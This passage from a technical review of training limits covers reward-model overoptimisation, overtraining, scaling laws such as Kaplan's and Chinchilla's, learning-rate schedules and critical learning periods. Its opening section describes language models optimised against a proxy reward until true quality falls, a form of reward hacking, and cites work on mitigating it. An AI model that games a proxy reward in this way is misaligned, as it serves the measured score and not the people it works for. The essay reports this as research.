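They optimised against the proxies in two ways. Best-of-$n$ sampling generates $n$ answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score, whereas reinforcement learning changes the language model itself, step by step. In both cases the true reward first rose and then fell. Let $d$ be the square root of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the distribution of answers has moved from that of the original model. The curves that fitted the true reward were

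$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}=d(\alpha-\beta d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}=d(\alpha-\beta\log d),$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ differ between the two methods and depend on the proxy. For best-of-$n$, the peak is at $d=\alpha/2\beta$, and the whole gain is gone at twice that distance. For reinforcement learning the peak is at $d=e^{\alpha/\beta-1}$, and the gain is gone at about 2.7 times that distance. Without a penalty on the divergence, $d$ grew roughly in proportion to the number of training steps. If the fitted curve holds that far, a run 2.7 times as long as the best one ends no better than the original model.

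Gao and colleagues found these formulas by trial, but the best-of-$n$ formula, which they chose using data up to $n=1{,}000$, correctly predicted the results up to $n=60{,}000$.

Gao and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to answers unlike those in the proxy's training data. If longer answers were always better in that data, for instance, the proxy may keep rewarding length after it has stopped helping. Random errors in the proxy would not necessarily cause the decline. If the proxy score were the true reward plus independent, normally distributed noise, and the true reward were also normally distributed, answers with higher proxy scores would still be better on average, though by less than the difference in scores.

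*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning curve also fits methods that train directly on preferences, without a separate reward model. Its measure of true reward was the share of comparisons that a model's answers won, as judged by GPT-4.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, ask how far it is worth optimising with a given amount of preference data. In their theory, the largest possible gain in true reward grows roughly like

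$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\;K\}},$$

where $M$ is the number of comparisons and $K$ is the permitted KL divergence. Beyond about $K=\log M$, moving further from the original model brings no more benefit. Ten times as many comparisons raise that threshold by only about 2.3. The formula fitted their experiments well, with proxies of up to 4 billion parameters and a gold model of 70 billion. It gives a ceiling on the gain, though, and does not itself imply that the true reward must fall.

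All these experiments use another model as the judge. Gao and colleagues point out that their set-up leaves out a further source of error, the gap between the labels people give and what they intend.

### Longer pretraining and fine-tuning

Developers first train a language model to predict large amounts of general text (*pretraining*), then train it further on a smaller dataset, for example to follow instructions (*fine-tuning*). In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned versions of OLMo-1B, an open model with about a billion parameters, saved at different points in its pretraining. Before fine-tuning, the model kept improving up to 3 trillion tokens (word fragments). But after fine-tuning for instructions, the 3-trillion-token version scored up to 3 per cent lower on AlpacaEval, a test of instruction following, and about 2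 per cent lower on ARC, a set of science questions, than the 2.3-trillion-token version. It performed roughly as well as a version pretrained on half as much text.

These losses are small, and models with 7 billion parameters showed none when pretrained on up to 3 trillion tokens. The saved versions came from a single run with a falling learning rate, so the later ones had trained both on more text and at lower rates. To separate the two causes, Springer and colleagues pretrained models of 15 to 90 million parameters on 4 to 128 billion tokens, lowering the learning rate to zero in every run. Random parameter changes of a fixed size did more damage to the models with longer pretraining. On several tasks, results after fine-tuning also got worse beyond some amount of pretraining, even with the fine-tuning learning rate tuned each time.

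They explain this with the two-layer linear networks discussed earlier, which learn the strongest features first. Learning a feature of strength $\sigma$ lowers the loss by $\sigma^2$. But if someone then adds noise of variance $\gamma^2$ to every weight of a network with $d$ inputs and outputs, the new feature adds $2d\gamma^2\sigma$ to the expected loss. Learning it therefore helps only if $\sigma>2d\gamma^2$. Pretraining eventually reaches features weaker than this, and learning them raises the expected loss after the noise. With $d=100$ and $\gamma^2=0.001$, a feature of strength 1 lowers that loss by 0.8, whereas one of strength 0.1 raises it by 0.01.

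Several papers from 2026 attribute more of the problem to the learning rate. Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026), in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, studied SmolLM3-3B, whose developers kept the learning rate constant for most of pretraining and lowered it near the end. When the rate fell, the model's *sharpness*, the curvature of the loss around its parameters, rose steeply, and so did the amount of general ability the model lost during fine-tuning. A given change to the parameters raises the loss more where the curvature is higher. Rofin and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence is correlational.

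Yano, Kiyono and colleagues (2026) provide more direct evidence in *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning* by varying the schedule itself. With 8 billion parameters, a model pretrained without lowering the learning rate scored 0.8 points below the best alternative before fine-tuning and 1.1 points above it afterwards. With a billion parameters, the advantage after fine-tuning was 0.3 points, or 0.7 in a longer run on 2 trillion tokens. Shrinking the step size, as Robbins and Monro's conditions for convergence require, brought the model closer to a minimum of the pretraining loss but made it a worse starting point for fine-tuning.

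*Training Dynamics Impact Post-Training Quantization Robustness* (2025) found a similar pattern when storing the parameters at lower precision. The resulting error jumped as the learning rate fell and was about the same for runs of 10 and 100 billion tokens. However, the learning rate probably does not explain everything, because it ended at zero in all of Springer and colleagues' small models and those with longer pretraining were still more fragile. (Longer runs on their schedule also spend more steps at low rates, so the experiment does not quite settle the matter.)

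Longer pretraining does not harm every kind of later training. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) found that models pretrained on more text improved faster under reinforcement learning, with a correlation of 0.84. The paper recommends an amount of pretraining close to the standard figure of about 20 tokens per parameter, and OLMo-1B showed harm only beyond about 2,000, so the two results need not conflict. *EvoLM* (2025) pretrained separate models on up to 320 billion tokens and found that more pretraining brought diminishing returns, and possibly some degradation, after both fine-tuning and reinforcement learning.

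### Changing the objective

People who judge methods by their limits can reasonably reply that a bad limit means the user has chosen the wrong objective. On this view, the user should correct the objective, for example by adding a penalty, so that running the method for longer does no harm.

For least squares this reply is almost entirely right, since ridge regression does at least as well as early stopping under the conditions above. The user still has to choose $\lambda$, usually with a validation set. Ridge regression needs a new solution for each $\lambda$, while a single run of gradient descent produces a series of candidates to compare, so early stopping may be preferable just to save computation. However, early stopping requires access to the intermediate iterates. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) points out that closed fine-tuning services do not provide them, and tries a much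 lower learning rate instead.

When a model is trained against a reward model, the usual penalty is on its KL divergence from the original model. Gao and colleagues found that this penalty made the true reward level off earlier but did not improve it at any given divergence, so its effect was "akin to early stopping". They caution that this result may depend on their settings. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) suggests that this happens because the penalty restricts how far the model can move but leaves the errors in the reward unchanged, and argues for correcting the reward itself.

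The form of the penalty also matters. In *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025), training with a well-tuned KL penalty stayed stable, while a penalty that only encouraged varied answers led to severe over-optimisation in one of the models tested. In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), periodically replacing the original model in the KL penalty with the current one worked better than keeping the penalty fixed. Gradually weakening the penalty also helped, but less.

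A penalty during fine-tuning can delay the harm from long pretraining, but Springer and colleagues prove for their linear networks that it also makes the model learn the new task less well. Changing the pretraining objective looks more promising. Han, Bordt and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity*, found that stronger weight decay during pretraining, which pulls the parameters harder towards zero, led to larger gains from fine-tuning, sometimes even when the pretrained model was worse.

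Watts, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting*, replaced the pretraining loss $L(\theta)$ with the highest loss within a small distance $\rho$ of the parameters $\theta$:

$$\min_\theta\;\max_{\|\epsilon\|\le\rho}L(\theta+\epsilon).$$

In a 60-million-parameter model, fine-tuning on code raised the pretraining loss by 0.1 instead of 0.5, for the same performance on code. In a billion-parameter model fine-tuned on mathematics, using the new objective for only the last 50 billion tokens reduced forgetting of earlier abilities by 31 per cent.

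Watts and colleagues found that models trained with the new objective forgot less than ordinary models with the same pretraining loss. This suggests that the objective does more than slow training down, which would make it equivalent to early stopping. On code, models trained this way also kept improving with further pretraining, while the ordinary models became more fragile. The longest of these runs used 192 billion tokens, or 3,200 per parameter, so nobody yet knows whether the improvement would continue to a limit.

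## Why training runs stop while the loss is still falling

With noisy data, stopping a run helps because later iterates are worse. Most large training runs stop even though later iterates would be better, because the hardware can do only a limited amount of computation in the time available, and that computation would be more useful elsewhere, for example in training a larger model.

### Approximation, estimation and optimisation

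Bottou and Bousquet, in *The Tradeoffs of Large Scale Learning*, start from the gap between a trained model's expected loss on new data and the lowest loss possible. They split it into three parts:

$$\mathcal E=\mathcal E_{\text{app}}+\mathcal E_{\text{est}}+\mathcal E_{\text{opt}}.$$

The approximation error $\mathcal E_{\text{app}}$ arises because even the best model in the chosen family is imperfect. The estimation error $\mathcal E_{\text{est}}$ arises because the model that best fits a finite training set differs slightly from the best model in the family. The optimisation error $\mathcal E_{\text{opt}}$ arises because the run stops before it reaches the minimum of the training loss.

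In what Bottou and Bousquet call a small-scale problem, the limit is the number of examples rather than time, so the user can continue training until the optimisation error is negligible. In a large-scale problem, time is the limit. *Optimization Methods for Large-Scale Machine Learning* explains that to optimise more accurately in the same time, the user may have to use fewer examples, which raises the estimation error, or a simpler family of models, which raises the approximation error.

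Suppose the estimation and optimisation errors are both 0.01, and stochastic gradient descent reduces the optimisation error like $1/t$. Cutting the optimisation error to 0.0001 takes about 100 times as many steps and brings the total of the two errors to 0.0101. If the estimation error falls roughly like $1/n$, doubling both the number of examples $n$ and the number of steps $t$ gives about the same total in only twice the time, because the time per step doesn't depend on the number of examples.

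Bottou and Bousquet conclude that stochastic gradient descent can give the best test loss for the time spent, despite being one of the worst optimisers. Their analysis assumes convex losses and compares upper bounds as the problem becomes very large, and they warn that the constants it omits matter a great deal in practice. This argument for stopping early is therefore also asymptotic, but in the size of the problem.

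### Stopping 10 per cent above the converged loss

For language models, the main choice of family is the number of parameters. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained Transformers, the type of network behind most language models, with up to 1.5 billion parameters. When there was enough text to avoid repetition, the test loss of a model with $N$ parameters after $S$ steps followed

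$$L(N,S)=\Big(\frac{N_c}{N}\Big)^{0.077}+\Big(\frac{S_c}{S}\Big)^{0.76},$$

with $N_c=6.5\times10^{13}$ and $S_c=2100$. The formula does not hold during an initial transient. Its first term is the *converged loss*, which the model would approach in an endless run, and the second is the part that remains because the run is finite.

For a given batch size, compute is proportional to $N\times S$, so on a fixed budget a model that is 1 per cent larger gets 1 per cent fewer steps. The extra parameters lower the first term by 0.077 per cent, and the missing steps raise the second by 0.76 per cent. At the best model size these two changes cancel:

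$$0.077\Big(\frac{N_c}{N}\Big)^{0.077}=0.76\Big(\frac{S_c}{S}\Big)^{0.76}.$$

The second term is then $0.077/0.76$, or about a tenth, of the first. The best use of any budget is therefore to stop when the loss is about 10 per cent above the converged loss. (Kaplan and colleagues let the best batch size depend on the loss. This does not alter the condition, because at the optimum a small change in model size leaves the loss the same.)

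They estimated that researchers typically stopped at about 2 per cent instead. If a run stops at a fraction $f$ above the converged loss, then for a given final loss

$$N\propto(1+f)^{1/0.077},\qquad S\propto(1+1/f)^{1/0.76}.$$

Raising $f$ from 2 to 10 per cent multiplies the number of parameters by 2.7 and divides the number of steps by about 7.7, so reaching the same loss takes 65 per cent less compute. For example, a model with a billion parameters needs about 118,000 steps to come within 2 per cent of its converged loss of 2.35, while a model with 2.7 billion parameters reaches the same loss in about 15,000. Both step counts are for a very large batch size, as in the formula.

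*PAGnol* (Launay, Tommasone and colleagues, 2021) used Kaplan and colleagues' equations to plan a family of French language models. The largest, with 1.5 billion parameters, was trained with about a fifth of the compute that the equations predict for convergence, as much as an earlier French model 13 times smaller had needed. All four sizes made one pass through the same text, so the smallest, with 124 million parameters, went past its predicted point of convergence and used nine times its optimal compute. These ratios are calculated from the equations, so they do not test whether the equations are correct.

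Kaplan and colleagues knew that their allocation could not hold indefinitely, because it uses most of any extra compute to add parameters and very little to add data. At around a trillion parameters and a trillion tokens, it predicts a lower loss than any model could reach with that much text, according to their own fit for limited data.

### Schedules and horizons

A common learning-rate schedule follows half a cosine wave from a peak $\eta_{\max}$ down to zero:

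$$\eta_t=\tfrac12\,\eta_{\max}\Big(1+\cos\frac{\pi t}{T}\Big).$$

The horizon $T$ is the planned number of steps in the run. As the learning rate falls, the jitter from random batches shrinks, which lowers the loss. Close to the horizon, the steps become so short that the parameters hardly move. The step sizes in the last tenth of the schedule add up to only 0.16 per cent of the run's total. The loss curve therefore flattens at the horizon, whatever the loss is by then. With a horizon twice as long, the curve would usually flatten later and at a lower loss, so a flat end is weak evidence that the model has nothing left to learn.

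The loss halfway through a long schedule is a poor estimate of the loss a shorter run could reach. At that point the learning rate is still half its peak and still causes jitter. A run planned to end at that step would already have lowered its learning rate further and would have a lower loss.

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, measured the effect with schedules between 1 and 5 times as long as the run. A schedule more than 25 per cent longer than the run clearly worsened the final loss. They argue that this had distorted Kaplan and colleagues' earlier allocation, because most of those runs shared one schedule of 250,000 steps. Losses measured early in that schedule made short runs look worse than they would have with a schedule of matching length. At small budgets this favoured small models, which can take more steps for the same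 compute. At larger budgets the runs came closer to the end of the schedule and this effect shrank, so the best model size seemed to grow faster with compute than it does.

Hoffmann and colleagues trained over 400 models with schedules matched to the length of each run. For ten times the compute, they recommend about 3.2 times as many parameters and tokens, whereas Kaplan and colleagues recommended 5.5 times the parameters and 1.8 times the tokens. To test this, they trained Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. It used the same compute as Gopher, an earlier model with 280 billion parameters trained on 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla scored 67.6 per cent on MMLU, a set of exam-style questions in 57 subjects, against Gopher's 60.0, and did better on nearly every other task. Chinchilla also used a better optimiser, so the allocation may not explain the whole difference.

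Chinchilla's ratio of 20 tokens per parameter has become the standard rule of thumb. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) found that the ratio stays near 20 under three ways of counting parameters.

Kaplan and colleagues agree with Hoffmann and colleagues that the best use of compute is to stop training before the model reaches the lowest loss it could. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) misleadingly attributes Kaplan and colleagues' error to extrapolating from early training instead of from runs trained to convergence. Hoffmann and colleagues' runs did not converge either, but each had a learning-rate schedule that ended when the run did.

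With a *warmup-stable-decay* schedule, the horizon doesn't have to be fixed at the start, because the learning rate stays constant for most of the run and falls only near the end. *Latent Feedback Is a Compute and Data Amplifier* (Huang, Dwivedi and colleagues, 2026) uses this schedule to get results for several horizons with less compute, by branching shorter runs off a main run and giving each its own decay.

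### How far Chinchilla stopped from its limit

Hoffmann and colleagues also fitted a formula to their final losses, with $D$ for the number of training tokens:

$$L(N,D)=1.69+\frac{406.4}{N^{0.34}}+\frac{410.7}{D^{0.28}}.$$

The constant 1.69 estimates the loss that no model can avoid, because text is partly unpredictable. For 70 billion parameters the second term is 0.083, so the loss with unlimited data would be 1.773. With 1.4 trillion tokens the last term is 0.163. By this formula, Chinchilla's training stopped when its loss was about 9 per cent above the value for unlimited data.

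The agreement with Kaplan and colleagues' 10 per cent is probably a coincidence, because the constants are wrong. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed 240 of the data points from a published plot and found that the formula fitted them badly. Rounding caused part of the misfit, and with the unrounded constants the figure is 8 per cent. The rest arose because Hoffmann and colleagues had averaged the errors over the data points instead of adding them up, which made the objective so small that their fitting program stopped before it had converged. Besiroglu and colleagues' fit has the same form, with an unavoidable loss of 1.8172, a parameter term of $482.01/N^{0.3478}$ and a data term of $2085.43/D^{0.3658}$.

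This fit puts Chinchilla's loss only about 4 per cent above what the model would reach with infinite data. It also implies an optimal ratio of about 20 tokens per parameter at this scale, which agrees with Hoffmann and colleagues' other two methods, whereas their original formula implied about 70.

The four per cent gap is small mainly because most of the loss is the unavoidable 1.8172. A larger model and more data could still remove 0.157, and the data term accounts for 0.075 of that, or nearly half. By the same balancing argument as before, the two terms are almost equal at the optimum because the exponents for parameters and tokens are now almost equal. The percentage gap also now depends on the budget. A billion-parameter model trained on 20 billion tokens stops about 16 per cent above its infinite-data loss.

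Training Chinchilla to within 1 per cent of the lowest loss possible for a model of its size would take about 60 trillion tokens, or 43 times the compute of its original training run.

### Training small models for longer

Training on 20 tokens per parameter minimises the loss for a given amount of training compute, but a developer also pays for *inference*, which is running the finished model for users. Training takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter for every token, and inference takes about two, so a smaller model costs less each time someone uses it. *Language Models Scale Reliably with Over-training and on Downstream Tasks* (Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues, 2025) defines *over-training* as training a model on more tokens per parameter than the compute-optimal ratio. The term does not imply that the model has got worse.

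The table shows how long smaller models must train to match Chinchilla's loss, according to Besiroglu and colleagues' formula. The last column gives the number of tokens users must process before the savings on inference offset the extra training.

| Parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter | Training compute | Tokens to break even |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 20 | 1 | – |
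| 35 billion | 3.6 trillion | 104 | 1.3 | 2.5 trillion |
| 20 billion | 16 trillion | 810 | 3.3 | 14 trillion |
| 14 billion | 137 trillion | 9,800 | 20 | 98 trillion |

Halving the model's size is worthwhile for any widely used service, since it adds only 30 per cent to the training compute. Further reductions soon require much more training compute, and a model with fewer than about 11 billion parameters never reaches Chinchilla's loss, however long it trains.

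The lower rows extrapolate a long way, but there is some evidence that such formulas hold for over-trained models. Gadre and colleagues used runs that took 300 times less compute to accurately predict the loss of a 1.4-billion-parameter model trained on 900 billion tokens, or 640 tokens per parameter.

Developers now train on far more than 20 tokens per parameter. In a survey of 257 base models, Huang and colleagues found that ordinary models with fewer than 1 billion parameters had a median of 6,800 tokens per parameter, compared with 1,040 for those with 1 to 10 billion and 210 for those with 10 to 100 billion. For mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters on each token, the median was 1,640 tokens per parameter in use.

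Even these runs end while the loss is still falling. *Agentic Large Language Models* puts the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 at about 1,900 tokens per parameter, or some 15 trillion tokens. On Besiroglu and colleagues' fit, such a model is about 1.6 per cent above the loss it would reach with unlimited data, and doubling the run would lower the loss by only about 0.007. Over-training has brought small models back to roughly the 2 per cent margin that Kaplan and colleagues considered wasteful. Training that far makes sense now because a small model is cheaper to use.

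The case for small models is stronger still when a system samples many answers to the same question. *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (Roberts, Cho and colleagues, 2026) counts a question as solved if at least one of $k$ answers is correct. If each answer is independently correct with probability $p$, the probability of solving the question is $1-(1-p)^k$. A 7-billion-parameter model can give ten answers with the compute a 70-billion-parameter model needs for one. If each of the ten has a 10 per cent chance of being correct, the smaller model solves the question with probability of about 0.65.

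When Roberts and colleagues counted the compute used for sampling, the best models were much smaller and far more over-trained than Chinchilla's ratio suggests. They confirmed this by training such models, which kept their advantage after fine-tuning even though over-trained models are harder to fine-tune. But all their models had fewer than a billion parameters, and the tasks were simple. Their measure also assumes that someone can recognise the correct answer among the $k$ samples, which is easy for a computer-checked proof but hard for an essay.

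### Why research studies stop early

Studies of training methods usually stop training long before a commercial run would, mainly because of cost. Hoffmann and colleagues note that developers can typically train a very large model only once, so they must choose its settings from smaller runs. Gadre and colleagues made their prediction for the 1.4-billion-parameter model with only about 100 hours of computing on one A100, a processor widely used for AI.

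A training budget also has to cover many configurations. Gadre and colleagues trained 435 small models to choose widths, depths, batch sizes and other settings, then 104 more for their main experiments. If every run had been ten times as long, the same budget would have covered a tenth as many models.

A fixed budget also makes comparisons fairer. When the loss falls as a power of the number of steps, no particular step marks the end of training, so "train until convergence" leaves the stopping point to the researcher's judgement. Hoffmann and colleagues avoided this in one of their methods by fixing nine compute budgets. For each budget, they trained models of different sizes, gave the larger ones fewer tokens, and compared the final losses.

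Comparing methods at equal budgets matters most when one method does more work per token. Huang and colleagues studied *latent feedback*, which feeds the top layer's output for one token into the network's input for the next. This takes about 1.2 times the training compute per token, so at equal compute the ordinary Transformer makes more passes through the data. When text was scarce, at 12.5 unique tokens per parameter, latent feedback needed 8 per cent more compute to reach the loss that the Transformer reached in two passes. At 400 tokens per parameter, it needed 44 to 48 per cent less compute.

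That comparison held the model size fixed. A Transformer enlarged to use the same compute per token as latent feedback did slightly better in every case in the fitted data, by 0.006 to 0.012. The larger Transformer costs more to run, so whether the comparison is fair depends on what users need to economise on.

Comparing two methods at the same budget shows which is better at that budget, but the order may change in a longer run. When Hoffmann and colleagues compared the optimisers Adam and AdamW, AdamW overtook Adam only about 80 per cent of the way through the schedule.

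### Comparing recipes by their asymptotes

The budget argument for stopping early assumes that compute is scarce and fresh text is plentiful. In *Pre-training Under Infinite Compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues cite estimates that the compute spent on pretraining grows fourfold a year, while the amount of text on the web grows by only 3 per cent, so they ask how best to train on a fixed amount of text with unlimited compute. This is a small-scale problem in Bottou and Bousquet's terms, regardless of the model's size.

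They allowed themselves 200 million tokens. The standard approach is to make more passes through the text and use a larger model, but beyond some point both raised the validation loss. The best result was 3.75. Kim and colleagues then tuned the weight decay along with the learning rate and the number of passes, and found that their largest models needed over 30 times the usual amount. With these settings the loss kept falling as the models grew, and it followed

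$$L(N)=\frac{0.05}{N^{1.02}}+3.43,$$

with $N$ in billions of parameters. Since a user with unlimited compute could always make the model larger, they rank recipes by the asymptote, 3.43 in this case, instead of by the loss at a chosen budget.

An *ensemble*, which averages the predictions of several separately trained models, did better. With 300 million parameters in each model, the fitted loss for an unlimited number of models was 3.34. When the size of the models was also unlimited, it was 3.17. The standard recipe would need an estimated 5.17 times as much text to match that.

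The loss of 3.17 is an extrapolation, and no trained model has reached it. It comes from fitting curves of loss against the number of models in the ensemble, then fitting another curve to their asymptotes. The curve for single models has three adjustable constants and only four data points, but its asymptote varied by at most 0.02 when Kim and colleagues repeated the work with different random seeds. That is much less than the differences between recipes. Measured losses also support the ranking. An ensemble of three models had a lower loss than the 3.43 predicted for a single model of unlimited size. Kim and colleagues' largest ensemble, five models of 1.4 billion parameters, matched what the standard recipe would achieve with 3.75 times as much text.

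Asymptotes can be useful even to someone who can only run a small model. Kim and colleagues used an ensemble of eight models to generate training text for one 300-million-parameter model, which kept 83 per cent of the ensemble's improvement and had a lower loss than the 3.43 asymptote.

These limits are taken as the size and number of models grow, but each training run still stops early, because training any one model indefinitely was not worthwhile even with unlimited compute. Single models made 8 or 16 passes through the text, as chosen by tuning, and models in an ensemble made twice as many.

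Kim and colleagues also repeated the experiments with up to 1.6 billion tokens and extrapolated to unlimited text. In that extrapolation, all the recipes had similar asymptotes, between 1.89 and 1.96, and approached them at similar rates. Ranking the recipes by their limits under unlimited compute is useful because the amount of text stays finite.

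## Whether the early phase of training fixes the result

On a convex problem with a single minimum, the early steps have no effect on where a run ends. A neural network usually has many sets of parameters that fit its training data, so the early steps could determine which set it reaches. Suppose a researcher changes the training method for the first quarter of a run and then changes it back. The effect of the change should disappear by the end if the loss function in use then determines the result, but it should still show in the final test accuracy if the path matters.

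Researchers have tested this by varying when they apply *regularisation*, meaning any change to training intended to improve results on new data rather than the fit to the training data. They have also varied the order of the training data.

### Weight decay and data augmentation at different times

Golatkar, Achille and Soatto (2019), in *Time Matters in Regularizing Deep Networks*, trained two convolutional networks, ResNet-18 and All-CNN, on CIFAR-10 and on CIFAR-100, a similar set of photographs with 100 classes instead of ten. They tested two kinds of regularisation. Weight decay was the ridge penalty with coefficient $\lambda$ applied to the network's weights, and data augmentation trained the network on randomly cropped and mirrored images. In different runs they stopped the regularisation partway, started it late, or applied it only during a 50-epoch window. The runs lasted 200 epochs,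 or up to 250 when the regularisation came very late.

Regularising for about the first 100 epochs gave the same test accuracy as regularising throughout, even though the network finished training on the unregularised loss. But when weight decay began at epoch 50 instead of at the start, ResNet-18's test error on CIFAR-10 rose from 5 to 7 per cent, although both runs finished with the same loss function.

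Golatkar and colleagues conclude that regularisation works by steering early training towards a region that contains many good solutions, and that it hardly matters which of these the network then reaches. They argue that theorists should study the transient instead of the final minimum. As evidence, they report that test accuracy correlated at 0.92 with the highest curvature a network reached during training, but at only 0.29 with its final curvature.

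### How much force a late intervention has

The learning rate in these experiments fell by 3 per cent every epoch, to about 5 per cent of its initial value by epoch 100. Weight decay multiplies the weights by $1-\eta\lambda$ at each step, so the total amount of decay is proportional to the sum of the learning rates over all steps. The first 100 epochs account for 95 per cent of that sum, so stopping weight decay at epoch 100 removes only 5 per cent of the total decay, whereas starting it at epoch 50 removes 78 per cent.

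The same calculation can be applied to the 50-epoch windows for ResNet-18:

| Epochs with weight decay | Share of the full run's decay | Gain in test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0–50 | 78% | 1.92 points |
| 25–75 | 37% | 1.39 points |
| 50–100 | 17% | 0.24 points |

The gain falls along with the dose, so the early epochs may matter only because their steps are longer.

Golatkar and colleagues considered whether the low learning rate had simply left the network stuck. They answer that the weights still moved when weight decay was switched on or off late in training. This shows that late weight decay had some effect, but not that it had enough. Much of the evidence is a change in the overall size of the weights, and these networks used batch normalisation, which makes the output insensitive to that size. (The accuracy results were similar without batch normalisation.)

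They also tried a stepwise schedule, which divided the learning rate by ten every 60 epochs, and saw much the same pattern. But the first 100 epochs account for 96 per cent of the total step size on that schedule too, so it does not distinguish between the two explanations. A constant learning rate would, and they tried one of 0.001, a hundredth of the usual starting value. They describe the result as inconclusive because the test error was almost twice as high as with the other schedules. A whole run at that rate applies only about 6 per cent as much weight decay as in the main experiments.

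Data augmentation is a problem for both explanations. Its effect also depends on the learning rate, yet applying it for 50 epochs helped about equally at any point in training. A low learning rate therefore did not prevent all late improvement, and the early phase had not fixed the result.

The falling learning rate has the same confounding effect in language models. Luo, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *How Learning Rate Decay Wastes Your Best Data in Curriculum-Based LLM Pretraining*, sorted training text from low to high quality. This clearly beat a random order at a constant learning rate, but the advantage shrank when the rate fell as the best text arrived, as it does under most schedules. Combining a gentler decay with averaging of the last few saved models raised benchmark scores by 1.64 per cent over random order in models with 1.5 billion parameters. In *Index SLM Technical Report*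 (2026), adding curated text in the last 10 per cent of training helped with a warmup-stable-decay schedule but slightly lowered the score with a cosine schedule, possibly because the learning rate was by then too low for the model to adapt to the new text.

### Critical periods in image networks

In biology, a *critical period* is a stretch of early development in which a temporary deficit does permanent harm. A kitten with one eye covered during this period never sees normally through that eye, while covering an adult cat's eye does little damage. Achille, Rovere and Soatto (2017), in *Critical Learning Periods in Deep Networks*, looked for the same effect in networks trained on CIFAR-10. They first trained each network on blurred images, made by shrinking the originals from 32 by 32 pixels to 8 by 8 and enlarging them again. After a varying number of epochs, they switched to the sharp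 images for another 160 epochs, so every network had the same amount of training on sharp images.

If the blur lasted beyond the first 40 to 60 epochs, the final error was up to three times as high as without it. Forty epochs of blur did the most harm when they began around epoch 30, and little or none when they began late.

Other deficits did less harm. Networks that started with upside-down images or shuffled labels recovered fully. Replacing the images with random noise did lasting harm, but less than blur did. Achille and colleagues suggest that a network trained on noise learns nothing about images, whereas one trained on blurred images learns that they contain no fine detail. Their measurements of how strongly the output depended on each layer fit this account. After a long period of blur, the network relied on its top layers. Its middle layers, which normally process small-scale structure,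 stayed underdeveloped even when the images were sharp again. Turning the images upside down did not change the balance between the layers.

The falling learning rate cannot explain all of this, because a critical period also appeared at a constant rate, although it lasted longer. A fully connected network trained on MNIST at a constant rate had a critical period too. Achille and colleagues say that no amount of further training repairs the damage, but 160 epochs cannot show that. Still, these experiments are much better evidence that the path matters than the weight-decay experiments are.

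The harm can also be limited to one part of the input. *Critical Learning Periods for Multisensory Integration in Deep Networks* (2022) describes networks that received two images through separate pathways. Blurring one image early in training permanently reduced the network's use of that input, even after 180 further epochs with both images sharp. The effect was larger in deeper networks.

### Competition between two pathways

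Kleinman, Achille and Soatto (2023), in *Critical Learning Periods Emerge Even in Deep Linear Networks*, reproduced the competition in deep linear networks, which can also show long plateaus. They kept the learning rate constant, so a falling rate could not be the cause.

A small example shows how it works. Two pathways, each with two equal weights, together have to produce a target $s$. If $a$ and $b$ are their contributions, gradient descent with small steps gives

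$$a'=2a(s-a-b),\qquad b'=2b(s-a-b).$$

Both contributions grow by the same percentage at any moment, so the ratio $a/b$ stays constant while both are training. With $s=1$ and both starting at 0.001, each ends at 0.5. If $b$ is blocked until $a$ has grown to 0.1, the ratio becomes 100 to 1 and stays there after the block ends, so $a$ finishes at 0.99 and $b$ at 0.01. Once $a+b$ has reached 1, both growth rates are zero and blocking either pathway has no effect. With more than two layers, the larger contribution grows by a higher percentage, so a small early lead widens and the effect of early blocking is stronger.

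Kleinman and colleagues found the same pattern in simulations with four layers in each pathway. Blocking one pathway for the first 150 epochs left the other to learn every feature. A block in the middle of training affected only the features the network had not yet learned, and a late block had almost no effect.

In this model, however, the early deficit doesn't change the network's output, which is 1 whether the contributions are 0.5 and 0.5 or 0.99 and 0.01. *Plastic Learning with Deep Fourier Features* (2024) adds that these critical periods come from an artificial defect in one half of the network, and that the other half compensates for it.

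Another experiment by Kleinman and colleagues did find a change in performance. They trained linear networks to fill in the missing entries of a 100-by-100 matrix, after first training them on a more complex one. With 2,000 of the 10,000 entries given, long training on the first matrix left two- and three-layer networks with a higher error, even after 30,000 further epochs on the second. With 3,000 or 4,000 entries given, the three-layer network recovered completely. The fewer entries are given, the more matrices fit them, and the early phase influences which of these the network learns.

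### Weight decay with the learning rate held constant

In *Delayed Effects of Temporary Weight Decay in Muon Pretraining*, Arefin, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2026) compared early and late weight decay in language models, a comparison that Golatkar and colleagues' constant-rate runs could not settle. They kept the learning rate constant for the first 90 per cent of training and applied weight decay in a window lasting 10 per cent of the run, so early and late windows shrank the weights by the same factor.

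The timing of the window still affected the final loss. In a model with 162 million parameters, a window at the very start of training lowered the loss by 0.018 and one starting a fifth of the way through lowered it by 0.024, but one starting 60 per cent of the way through raised it by 0.006. Early windows also lowered the loss and late ones raised it in models with 405 million and 1.4 billion parameters.

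Weight decay can raise the loss before it lowers it, so the shorter time left after a late window could explain the difference. At 405 million parameters, however, the early windows were already beneficial 2,430 steps after they ended, and the late window was followed by the same number of steps. The comparison is imperfect because the steps after the late window included the final drop in the learning rate.

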